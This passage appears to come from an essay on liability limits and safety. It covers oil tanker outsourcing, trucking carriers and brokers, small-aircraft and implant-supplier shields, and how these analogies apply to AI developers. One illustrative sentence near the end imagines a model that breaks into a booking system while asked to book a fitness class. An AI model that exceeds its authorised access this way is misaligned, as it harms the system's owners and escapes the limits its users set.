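Brooks uses a numerical example to explain why an oil company might keep the work in-house instead. A shipment is worth 100 if it arrives safely. An accident makes it worthless and does 1,000 of harm. Careful shipping costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while careless shipping costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. The oil company can pay for the harm in full, but an independent carrier has only 500, and the oil company cannot see how careful the carrier is.

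If the oil company ships the oil itself and takes care, the shipment is worth 99 on average. The company spends 10 on care and expects to pay 10 in damages, so it keeps 79. If it were careless, it would keep only 76. If it hires a careless carrier instead, the shipment is worth 98. The carrier spends 2 on care and expects to pay 10 in damages, because it can pay only half of the harm. Together the two companies keep 86, which is 7 more than the oil company would keep by shipping the oil carefully itself, but victims bear an average of 10 in unpaid harm.

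Now suppose there is a probability q that the oil company has to pay what the carrier can't. The companies' joint profits are then:

| Who ships the oil | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company, careless | 76 | 56 |
| Oil company, careful | 79 | 69 |
| Independent carrier, careless | 86 − 10q | 86 − 30q |
| Independent carrier, careful | 84 − 5q | 84 − 15q |

If the harm is 1,000, hiring the careless carrier pays only if q is below 70%. If the harm doubles, q must be below about 57% (17/30).

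The oil company might prefer to hire the carrier and reward it for taking care, but the necessary reward would be too large. Taking care costs the carrier an extra 8 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the oil company promised it the full 100 for a safe arrival, an accident would cost the carrier that 100 and its own 500. Taking care would then save the carrier only 6 on average, which is less than the 8 it costs.

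In Brooks's example, raising the damages brings the work back in-house only if the oil company is already quite likely to have to pay for the carrier's accidents. If that probability, q, is 20%, outsourcing earns the companies an extra 5 when the harm is 1,000 and an extra 11 when it is 2,000. If q is below one half, outsourcing remains the better choice however large the harm becomes. Brooks concludes that higher liability leads to less outsourcing as long as there is some chance that the oil company must pay, which is a broader claim than his numbers support.

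Brooks argues that American oil companies faced a real chance of having to pay for spills. Some state laws made the cargo's owner liable, and courts could hold a company liable if it controlled its contractor or hired an incompetent one. Customers and investors might also blame the oil company for a spill, whatever the courts decided.

### Who carried the oil?

Brooks collected figures on crude oil that ships and barges carried between American ports. The "majors" in his data are roughly the 20 largest oil companies in the United States.

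| Year | Total crude shipped (million tons) | Shipped by the majors (million tons) | Majors' share of crude | Majors' share of tanker capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 199.2 | 55.5 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1991 | 171.2 | 110.3 | 64.4% | 31% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% | 42% |

The majors' share more than doubled in 1990 and stayed high, though the industry had predicted the opposite. In the United Kingdom, which didn't raise liability at the time, the majors shipped 12% more domestic crude in 1990, but the increase disappeared the next year.

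The timing of the American jump is odd, though. The act became law on 18 August, when 63% of the year had passed. If the majors had kept their 1989 share until then and carried every barrel afterwards, their share for the year would have been only about 55%. Either they began increasing their share earlier, perhaps because of the Exxon Valdez spill or new state laws, or part of the jump comes from a change in the records.

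The majors also owned no more of the tanker fleet in 1991 than in 1989. They could still have carried more oil by leasing ships without crews and operating them, and Brooks would count that oil as theirs because his figures are based on who operated the ship. He found a similar jump using other lists of companies, but those checks used the same shipping records, so they do not rule out a change in how companies reported their operations.

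The domestic trade is also an imperfect test of the prediction because American law reserves it for American ships. Foreign-flagged single-ship companies could compete to carry imports, but not to carry oil from Alaska to California.

The best contemporary evidence on imports is *Transporting U.S. Oil Imports* (Rowland and Trench 1992), a report for the US Department of Energy. Rowland and Trench compared the tankers that served the United States in 1989 and 1991 and interviewed oil companies, shipowners and insurers. They found that the vast majority of tanker owners had stayed in the American trade. Companies were still restructuring to protect their assets, but the quality of the ships seemed to be improving.

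The prediction may have had little chance to come true at first. The government did not enforce the new insurance requirements until the end of 1994, so independent carriers could continue under the old ones. Some delayed longer by changing a ship's operator, which let the shipowner apply under the old rules for another three years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615.

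An oil company could keep its shipping in-house without putting the parent company's assets at risk. Many oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon Shipping became Sea-River, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Exxon gave the new law as one reason for the change but denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Brooks counts oil carried by such subsidiaries as carried by the parent companies, so his figures combine companies that accepted the risk with companies that may have been trying to limit it.

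Wood's dissertation, *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, uses differences between state laws to test the effect of vicarious liability more directly. It finds that tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports where the cargo's owner could be liable for a spill. This fits Brooks's model, in which a higher q makes outsourcing less attractive. Like Brooks's data, though, the finding is about who carried the oil and doesn't measure how carefully they carried it.

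### Did the ships become safer?

Tankers and barges spilled much less oil in the United States after 1990. They spilled an average of 4.6 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1989, or about 3.5 million without the Exxon Valdez spill, and about 0.8 million a year from 1991 to 1996, according to Coast Guard figures that Brooks reproduces. The number of spills fell from 704 in 1989 to 435 in 1996, though it had already fallen by almost half during the 1980s.

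Liability was only one of several possible causes. The Oil Pollution Act also required tankers to have double hulls, which are less likely to leak after a collision. This requirement probably explains little of the early improvement, because it was not due to take full effect until 2010. New rules on operations and spill planning could have had an effect sooner.

Rowland and Trench found that shipowners of every type and size were revising their safety procedures, and that oil companies were inspecting hired tankers more thoroughly. This is closer to direct evidence of care than the figures on who carried the oil. But the finding relies partly on confidential interviews with companies that had an interest in appearing careful, and oil companies funded the institute that produced the report.

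Brooks's model assumes that the oil company cannot see how careful the carrier is. Inspections are expensive and imperfect, but they can reveal a corroded hull or an untrained crew. If oil companies responded to liability by inspecting independent tankers, they may have reduced this problem without doing all the shipping themselves.

Ownership by a rich company did not guarantee care either. The Exxon Valdez belonged to Exxon's own shipping subsidiary. Comparing independent carriers with the oil majors therefore requires accident rates for both, not just a list of disasters involving poor shipowners.

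Franks and colleagues provide some evidence about ships whose owners had little left to lose. Financially distressed owners sold ships for about 23% less than other owners did, and poor maintenance explained about half of the discount. Owners abandoned 681 ships in the data, and about 85% of those were worth so little that the port had to pay to have them towed to a breaker's yard. Franks and colleagues also found that low-value, badly maintained ships caused many of the oil spills in their sample.

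The theory predicts that a company whose only asset is a nearly worthless ship will neglect it. But an owner in financial trouble may also be unable to afford repairs, and old ships break down more often whoever owns them. Age is the strongest single predictor of whether port inspectors will detain a ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*.

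Single-ship companies are so common that they own good ships as well as bad ones. To find out whether the structure itself makes owners less careful, researchers would need to compare ships of the same age and type owned by single-ship companies and by companies with more to lose. The evidence from distressed owners supports the broader idea that owners maintain ships less when they have little at stake, but it cannot separate the effect of limited liability from that of being short of money.

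### How courts reached the companies behind two tankers

On 16 March 1978, the Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany after its steering failed. It spilled 68 million gallons of oil, about six times as much as the Exxon Valdez. The registered owner was a Liberian subsidiary of Standard Oil of Indiana, an American oil company later called Amoco. France belonged to the 1969 convention, which would have capped the owner's liability, but the French victims sued in Chicago.

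In 1984, a federal judge held that another Amoco subsidiary had been negligent in maintaining the steering gear and training the crew. He also held the parent liable, both for its own negligence and because it controlled its subsidiaries. Neither the convention nor the corporate structure ultimately protected the parent, but the victims waited 14 years for the final award, which came in 1992 and totaled about $200 million with interest.

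Critics of single-ship companies had ships like the Erika in mind. The Erika was 24 years old when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying fuel oil for the French company Total. Its registered owner was a Maltese company, and a separate firm managed it.

Total had a system for vetting the tankers it used, and French courts convicted it of causing pollution because it had vetted the Erika carelessly. In 2010, an appeal court in Paris upheld the conviction but decided that the convention's channelling rule protected Total from civil damages. France's highest court disagreed about the damages in 2012, finding that Total had been reckless and had therefore lost the protection.

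The case creates a dilemma like the one facing parent companies that supervise their subsidiaries. If Total had never promised to vet its tankers, the prosecutors would have had a weaker case. Brooks describes an American case in which Standard Oil of California gave safety manuals to an independent contractor, and the court treated this as evidence that the company controlled the contractor. Yet oil companies inspected hired tankers more after 1990. They apparently thought preventing spills was worth the risk of taking on more responsibility.

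### The Dali and the 1851 cap

The container ship Dali lost power twice as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, both based in Singapore, tried to use the 1851 statute to cap their liability at about $43.7 million.

The ship's owners and operators agreed to pay far more than the cap. In October 2024, they agreed to pay the federal government $102 million, Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2026, they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the cap, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). They also agreed to pay the state's insurer $350 million, the ABA Journal reports.

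No court has decided whether Grace Ocean and Synergy were entitled to the liability cap. In January 2026, Judge James Bredar allowed Synergy to seek the cap alongside Grace Ocean, although Maryland argued that the statute protects only owners (Insurance Journal, 2026). A trial on the question was due to start on 1 June, but the judge postponed it indefinitely because the companies had settled most of the claims (The Maritime Executive, *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*, 2026).

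The risk of losing the cap at that trial may explain why the companies paid so much. Insurance probably mattered too. Maryland says it examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not recover more. The cap might have looked more attractive to companies without insurance, but the victims would then have had little to collect with or without the cap.

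Another rule still protects the companies from many of the bridge collapse's economic costs. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, people generally cannot claim for income lost because of a negligent accident unless it damaged their property. On 25 August 2026, Bredar used that rule to dismiss most of the remaining claims, including those of dockworkers and a sugar company (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). The city of Baltimore can still claim for damage to its water main. A shipowner that expects this rule to apply has no financial reason to consider the lost income it excludes, even if the shipowner can afford to pay for it.

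The companies blame the shipbuilder, Hyundai, which federal accident investigators also found at fault. A judge in Pennsylvania dismissed their lawsuit against it, and they have asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. Maryland plans to pursue Hyundai as well.

Investigators traced the first blackout to a loose wire. Federal prosecutors blame the second on Synergy's use of a fuel pump that could not restart automatically. They allege that, with the proper pumps, the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge. In May 2026, they charged two Synergy companies and a former technical superintendent, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, with crimes including misconduct causing death. AP (2026) reports that the trial is due in October 2027.

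If that is true, a manager that hoped to rely on the 1851 cap skipped an important precaution. But the manager could not safely have relied on the cap if the people running the company knew about the pump, because their knowledge can remove its protection. Nair told investigators that he hadn't known, and prosecutors have charged him with making false statements.

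## What have thinly capitalised trucking firms shown?

A trucking company can operate with very little money of its own, because it can lease its trucks or borrow to buy them. The liability insurance that federal law requires is enough to pay for most crashes, but a fatal crash can cost several times the required coverage.

### A nationwide carrier with $25,000

On 21 August 1984, a truck hit Konrad Radaszewski's motorcycle and seriously injured him. The driver worked for Contrux, a subsidiary of Telecom Corporation. Radaszewski sued in Missouri, where Telecom itself had done nothing, so he could keep Telecom in the case only by piercing Contrux's corporate veil. In *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corporation* (1992), the Eighth Circuit sided with Telecom, two to one.

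Contrux had started with $25,000 in capital, although it was to operate nationwide with at least $1 million of equipment. Telecom provided most of its funding to Contrux as loans. Contrux lost money in each of its four active years, and by 1985 it owed Telecom more than $750,000, secured by a mortgage on everything Contrux owned.

Lending to a subsidiary in this way can protect a parent's money from accident victims. Suppose a subsidiary owns $1 million of trucks and a victim wins $3 million in court. If the parent funded the trucks by buying shares in the subsidiary, the victim can take the trucks. If the parent instead lent the $1 million with the trucks as security, the parent can take the trucks first and leave the victim nothing.

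The majority accepted that Contrux had too little capital in the accounting sense. But Contrux had $11 million of liability insurance, more than federal rules required. The judges reasoned that thin capital matters because it suggests that a parent deliberately or recklessly set up a company that could not pay its debts. They thought insurance was evidence against this, perhaps even better evidence than a healthy balance sheet.

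The insurer that provided $10 million of the cover became insolvent two years after the accident. Only the first $1 million, from another insurer, apparently remained in force. The majority found no evidence that Telecom or Contrux had expected the insolvency, and held that choosing the wrong insurer was at most a business mistake. It permanently dismissed Radaszewski's claim against Telecom before any court had decided whether Contrux was liable for the crash.

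Judge Heaney dissented. He wanted a trial because he thought a jury might find that Telecom knew, or should have known, that the insurer was weak. When the majority asked why anyone would buy insurance from a company they expected to fail, Heaney replied that it was a cheap way to comply with federal rules. The regulator apparently accepted proof of insurance without checking whether the insurer could pay.

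Contrux paid $5,480 for the $10 million of cover in the year of the accident. At that price, one full claim would equal about 1,800 years of premiums. The majority saw no evidence that the price was below the market rate, and claims that large may have been very rare.

Under the majority's approach, a parent can protect itself by buying enough insurance for its subsidiary. Shavell showed that a company with few assets would not otherwise want this cover, so the approach gives the parent a reason to buy it. But the parent has little reason to investigate the insurer, since the parent is safer if it doesn't know about any problems.

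The parent's incentive to prevent crashes then depends largely on whether safer driving lowers the premium. Contrux apparently paid about $22,000 a year for all its insurance. A 10% discount for better maintenance would have saved it about $2,200 a year, too little to pay for much maintenance on a nationwide fleet.

### The $750,000 minimum

Contrux had far more insurance than many carriers have to buy. Under a 1980 statute, the federal minimum for a large truck carrying ordinary freight between states has been $750,000 since 1985. Trucks with hazardous cargo need $1 million or $5 million. *Transportation Year in Review 2024*, from the law firm Barclay Damon, notes that the limits had not risen in 40 years and that industry opposition had defeated recent attempts to raise them.

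The minimum would be about $2.3 million today if it had kept up with consumer prices since 1985. Eduard Zaloshnja and Ted Miller, in *Unit Costs of Medium and Heavy Truck Crashes* (2007), estimated that a fatal crash involving a large truck cost an average of $3.6 million, or roughly $6 million at today's prices. Their figure includes lost earnings and a value for lost quality of life, so it measures harm to society rather than what a court would award.

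Suppose a carrier with $150,000 of its own and the minimum $750,000 of insurance causes $6 million of harm. The carrier and its insurer would together pay $900,000, or 15%. With $2.3 million of insurance, they would pay about 41%. Many carriers buy $1 million of cover because their customers require it, but that would still leave most of the harm unpaid. As with oil tankers, premiums reflect the harm only up to the insured amount.

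### Closing and starting again

Insurers and customers can respond to a carrier's safety record only if the record stays with the carrier. Some owners close a company with a bad record and register a new one, often with the same trucks and drivers. The new company, known in the industry as a "chameleon carrier", may get cheaper insurance and more work than the old one could. It generally does not owe the old company's debts unless a court treats it as a continuation of the same business.

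Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, searched federal registration data for new carriers that might be chameleons. It looked for applicants whose details matched those of an earlier carrier with a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. Its report, *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), identified 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. The 2010 figure was about 1.7% of that year's 65,631 applications, according to FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies*.

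| New applicants | Share involved in severe crashes |
|---|---|
| With signs of being a chameleon carrier | 18% |
| Without such signs | 6% |

Crashes involving the suspect carriers killed 217 people and injured 3,561 from 2005 to 2010, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports.

These figures suggest that a carrier's old record helps to predict its future crashes, so letting owners erase it is dangerous. They do not show that being able to erase it made owners careless. GAO picked out carriers linked to companies with problems such as safety violations, and those owners might have run dangerous fleets under any name. The comparison also counts carriers rather than crashes per mile, so some of the gap could come from how much each group drove.

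When GAO did its study, the federal truck safety regulator screened only bus companies and household movers for chameleons, and these made up just 2% of new applicants. The regulator extended the screening to freight carriers in 2016, but the problem has continued. In November 2026, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) listed reincarnated companies among the transportation department watchdog's targets.

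Congress is also considering two bills. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain carriers' registrations (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). The SAFE Act takes a different approach to detecting repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, 2026).

### Are poorer carriers more dangerous?

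Trucking companies in better financial health tend to have better safety records, as Rodrigo Britto, Thomas Corsi and Curtis Grimm found in *The Relationship Between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (2010). The judgment-proof theory predicts this. But, as with shipowners, a poorer carrier may not be able to afford repairs, and dangerous driving can make a carrier poor.

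Research on airlines suggests that a shortage of money itself affects safety. Nancy Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), found that less profitable American airlines had more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Airlines carry much more insurance than trucking firms, so their victims are less likely to go unpaid. This makes a liability shield a less likely explanation for Rose's result than for a similar result in trucking.

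Neither study separates the effect of weak finances from the effect of using a liability shield. Researchers could do so by comparing carriers that are equally short of money but differ in whether a rich parent company would have to pay for their crashes. They could also study a rise in the minimum insurance requirement, which would change how much of the harm carriers and their insurers pay for without making the carriers richer.

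### Why brokers hire small carriers

A manufacturer that needs to move a load often asks a freight broker to find a truck. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of American freight, choosing from more than 780,000 carriers. A broker keeps the difference between what its customer pays and what the carrier charges, so it has a reason to hire a cheap carrier. Small carriers are sometimes the cheapest.

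Suppose a careful carrier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $6 million crash on a trip. A careless one has a 3 in 100,000 chance and charges $100 less. Hiring the careless carrier saves $100 but adds $120 of expected harm, so the broker should hire the careful one. If the broker is never liable, though, it can earn an extra $100 by hiring the careless one.

Now suppose the broker must pay the $5.1 million that the careless carrier and its insurer cannot, but owes nothing if it chose a careful carrier. Hiring the careless carrier then costs the broker an expected $153 in damages, which is more than it saves. The expected cost is lower if victims often fail to prove the broker negligent. In this example, the broker has a financial reason to choose the careful carrier only if victims would succeed in at least about two-thirds of cases.

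### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

For years, brokers argued that federal law protected them from such damages. A 1994 law bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, and Congress extended it to brokers in 1995. States may still regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles", but brokers said this exception did not cover the choice of a carrier. Federal appeals courts in the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits agreed with them, while those in the Sixth and Ninth let victims sue.

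Shawn Montgomery had stopped his truck at the side of a road in Illinois when another truck hit it, and he lost a leg. The other driver worked for Caribe Transport II, which the broker C.H. Robinson had hired. Montgomery said that federal regulators had already given Caribe a "conditional" safety rating after finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson should have known it was dangerous to hire Caribe.

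In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the US Supreme Court unanimously let the claim against the broker, C.H. Robinson, proceed. Justice Barrett reasoned that a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns motor vehicles because it concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. The court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, thought the case was closer. Congress required carriers, but not brokers, to buy insurance, which suggested to him that it had not expected victims to sue brokers. But federal rules require brokers to choose a registered carrier and do little else to make them choose a safe one. If the law also barred these lawsuits, brokers would face almost no safety rules when choosing a carrier.

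Kavanaugh accepted that trucking companies are best placed to monitor their own trucks and drivers. But brokers sometimes learn that a carrier is unsafe, and liability gives them a reason to act. He expected brokers that choose reputable carriers to win most lawsuits, but warned that even successful defences cost money and that consumers would pay part of that cost.

The ruling did not change the legal position of the businesses whose goods the trucks carry, according to the law firm McCarter & English. Victims could already try to sue those businesses for hiring an unsafe carrier.

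### How brokers responded

Brokers soon became more selective. Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026) describes an Illinois broker, Daniel Ilg, who cut his list of usable carriers from at least 15,000 to a little over 8,000. Wolfe (2026) also reports in *The for-hire market is rewriting broker-carrier relations* that brokers are turning to vetted, established fleets. The freight analysis firm FTR considers the industry's reaction overblown but thinks it could make the roads safer.

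More selective brokers do not necessarily choose safer carriers. Ilg used to rely partly on his staff's experience with each carrier, but he now uses only government safety data because he expects decisions based on it to be easier to defend in court. If his staff had learned things about carriers' safety that the data do not show, he may be rejecting some good carriers and accepting some worse ones. A chameleon carrier might also pass his test, since it has no bad record under its new name.

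A Texas jury verdict in July 2026 increased brokers' fears. The jury recommended $604 million in damages against the broker C.H. Robinson and two other defendants over a 2021 pile-up in Mississippi that killed four people. C.H. Robinson says that it will appeal, and that the carrier had the highest federal safety rating and had safely completed almost 270 loads for it. If a broker can lose even after choosing a carrier like that, checking safety ratings will protect it less, and it may have less reason to pay for the checks.

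The victims in Texas also argued that C.H. Robinson had controlled the shipment closely enough to be responsible for the crash. Brokers therefore face much the same problem as parent companies that supervise their subsidiaries. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty of overseeing carriers properly without controlling them so closely that the broker becomes liable for what they do.

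It is too early to tell whether *Montgomery* has reduced crashes. Researchers may eventually be able to study it as Akey and Appel studied *Bestfoods*, by comparing the circuits where brokers lost their protection with those where they already had none. That comparison will be harder for trucks than for chemical plants, because trucks cross state lines and brokers may use the same list of carriers nationwide.

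## Did products become less safe when lawmakers shielded their makers?

A statute can protect a company that could easily pay damages, unlike a thinly capitalised trucking firm, which escapes them because it has no money. After Congress protected the makers of older small aircraft in 1994, accidents involving those planes fell, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

### Planes past their eighteenth birthday

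Until 1994, an American aircraft maker could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of liability concerns, and Piper went bankrupt. Pilots' associations lobbied Congress to shield the makers, even though their members would lose the right to sue.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars product liability claims over aircraft that have fewer than 20 seats and are at least 18 years old. A new part has its own 18-year limit, which starts at installation. About two-thirds of small aircraft were already past the age limit when the act passed.

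Moving liability from makers to users normally changes how much care both take, so it is hard to tell whose behaviour caused a change in accidents. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) realised in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that the 1994 act largely avoids this problem. A company cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents when planes reach that age should come from their owners and pilots.

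They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared the change in accident risk after 1994 for planes over 18 years old with the change for younger planes, allowing for the model, the year of manufacture and the usual effects of age. In an average year, about 0.7% of planes had an accident. The act cut that risk by about 11% for the planes it covered. The published version of the study puts the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

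Several checks support the result. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the act also became about 12% less likely to have an accident. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended that Congress had passed the act in 1987, they found no such drop. When they compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, they found a drop of about 15%, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Owners and pilots also changed how they used their planes. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, because the pilots in those accidents should be fairly typical. After the act, more of these pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans, and inspections rose by 14.5%.

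Part of the fall in accidents therefore came from people flying less rather than more carefully. The act also did not clearly reduce serious accidents. When Helland and Tabarrok separated accidents by severity, only minor ones fell. Minor accidents were just 12% of the total, so they would have had to almost disappear to explain the whole drop, and Helland and Tabarrok themselves think that is too large a change. Pilots may have had little room to reduce serious crashes because they already had strong reasons to avoid them. Still, the lack of a clear fall in serious accidents makes the paper's estimate of 58 fewer deaths doubtful, because the estimate assumes that deaths fell in line with accidents.

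### Why old planes say little about new designs

The planes whose makers were shielded in 1994 were built in 1976 or earlier, when the makers had no reason to expect the shield. Fear of lawsuits may already have made those planes safer. The study shows what happened when owners of existing planes could no longer sue, but not how a company would design a plane if it knew from the start that it would be shielded.

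Even a study of planes designed after 1994 would test only a partial shield, because their makers remain liable for the first 18 years. Suppose a new plane will fly for 40 years and cause the same expected harm in each of them. At 5% interest, the first 18 years account for about 68% of the present value of the damages. The act would therefore remove only about a third of the incentive that liability gives the maker to design a safer plane, while immunity from the day of sale would remove all of it.

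A manufacturer can also help prevent accidents after the sale, such as by telling owners which parts tend to fail. Helland and Tabarrok treat the maker's care as fixed, so their estimate would include the effect of any cut in such warnings. Accidents fell anyway, but an aircraft maker has much less control over a 20-year-old plane than an AI developer has over a model running on its own servers.

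Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes more expensive. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90% and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also increased sales of homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

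If this is right, a liability shield could make flying safer overall even if each new design were slightly less safe, because more owners would replace old planes. The size of the effect depends on how much of the collapse in sales was due to liability. If the recession of the early 1980s also kept buyers away, Nelson and Drews's estimate may be too high.

### Five cents' worth of plastic

In the medical implant industry, patients sued a supplier because the manufacturer could not pay. Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, but the implants later began to break apart inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer.

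Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. More than 1,600 patients and their spouses sued DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

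DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, as patients sued over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

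Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, since the failure of those products might have discouraged inventors for other reasons. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. The fall was larger among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Operations involving implants did not noticeably decline, so falling demand from frightened patients probably does not explain the result.

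The suppliers' own polymer research did not suffer. Implants made up a tiny part of the market for these materials, so suppliers lost little when they stopped selling to implant makers. Device makers that had no other source suffered most of the damage.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempts suppliers of raw materials and components from most liability for implants. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because device makers were also finding new materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

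None of this shows whether patients became safer. Fewer new implants could mean fewer failures, but also fewer treatments that work. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not fully count the injuries patients might have avoided.

### How a polymer resembles an AI model

A developer that licenses one model to thousands of deployers is in a similar position to DuPont. It earns little from each deployer, it cannot easily learn how all of them use the model, and it is the obvious company to sue if a deployer goes bankrupt. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI start-ups could lose access to suppliers in the same way. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical advice, for example, might refuse to sell to any medical start-up, even a careful one.

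That could be good for safety if, for example, a developer refused to sell its model for medical advice because it knew the advice was dangerous. The implant case was more worrying because suppliers withdrew from the whole market instead of separating safe devices from dangerous ones.

The comparison is weaker when the model itself causes the accident. DuPont sold an ordinary industrial material, and Vitek decided to put it in people's jaws. A developer decides how its model behaves, so if a user asks the model to book a fitness class and it breaks into the booking system, the developer's training and testing probably contributed.

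Congress drew a similar line in the 1998 act. A supplier loses its protection if it helps to design, test or produce the implant, or if its material is dangerous or defective. An equivalent rule for AI might protect a developer if a deployer recklessly used its sound model. It would help a developer much less if the model had failed to follow its instructions.

### Did doctors want safer devices when patients could sue?

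Weaker liability can reduce invention too. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that companies patented fewer medical devices, on average, after states made it harder to win malpractice claims against doctors. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to buy equipment that makes injuries less likely, so protecting doctors can shrink the market for such equipment.

That finding fits the theory that a shield weakens the demand for safety, and it shows that the effect reached companies the law had not shielded. But the study counted patents, so it doesn't show whether more patients were injured.

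Lawsuits against device makers seem to affect what they sell more than what they invent. Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that leading companies introduced fewer new products in categories where patients had sued, even if they were not defendants, but their patenting did not slow. The companies may have held back dangerous devices, useful ones or both.

### Are customers and regulators enough?

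Although Shavell worked out why companies that cannot pay damages take too little care, he and Polinsky argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that product liability often adds little to safety, because customers and regulators already punish companies for selling dangerous products.

Customers can react very strongly to safety scares. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. A government study later blamed the drivers, so customers can also punish a company for a defect its product may not have.

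Regulators set safety standards for cars, drugs, aircraft and many household goods. Polinsky and Shavell think regulation and pressure from customers both work best for widely sold products, since journalists and officials pay more attention to them. They accept that customers react less when harm is rare, hard to trace or slow to appear. For example, buyers may not understand why a lawnmower needs a guard against flying stones, and regulators may overlook the need for one too. The threat of a lawsuit could then lead the manufacturer to fit one.

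Polinsky and Shavell tested their argument against research on three industries:

| Product | What happened to liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Costs rose about ninefold from 1976 to 1986 | Fatal accident rates fell more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability grew between 1950 and 1988 | No measurable effect on deaths |
| Whooping cough, diphtheria and tetanus vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year to 217 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

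They also count the high cost of lawsuits, which might justify a shield but has no bearing on whether it makes products less safe.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that a few inconclusive studies cannot justify abandoning a whole body of law. They argued that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. Almost anything that makes a plane fly reliably also makes it safer, so its maker would work hard on safety even without lawsuits. Vaccine makers have few alternative designs, so more lawsuits could not easily have led to a safer vaccine.

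John Graham's car research is less one-sided than the table suggests. He also examined five specific problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tanks. He concluded that companies would eventually have made each improvement without liability, but he also found that liability had contributed to most of them and had sometimes brought them forward. A few years' delay can matter a great deal. For example, defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them.

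Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that markets, regulators and lawsuits reinforce one another. A lawsuit can uncover a defect, which the press then reports and regulators investigate. If so, a shield would also weaken the market pressure and regulation that Polinsky and Shavell rely on. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that lawsuits can have this effect, but doubt it matters much for widely sold products, because their problems usually come to light anyway.

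In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) pointed out that their critics had not cited any study showing that product liability reduced accidents. They also denied that they wanted to abolish it for all widely sold products, because they thought its value depends on the product.

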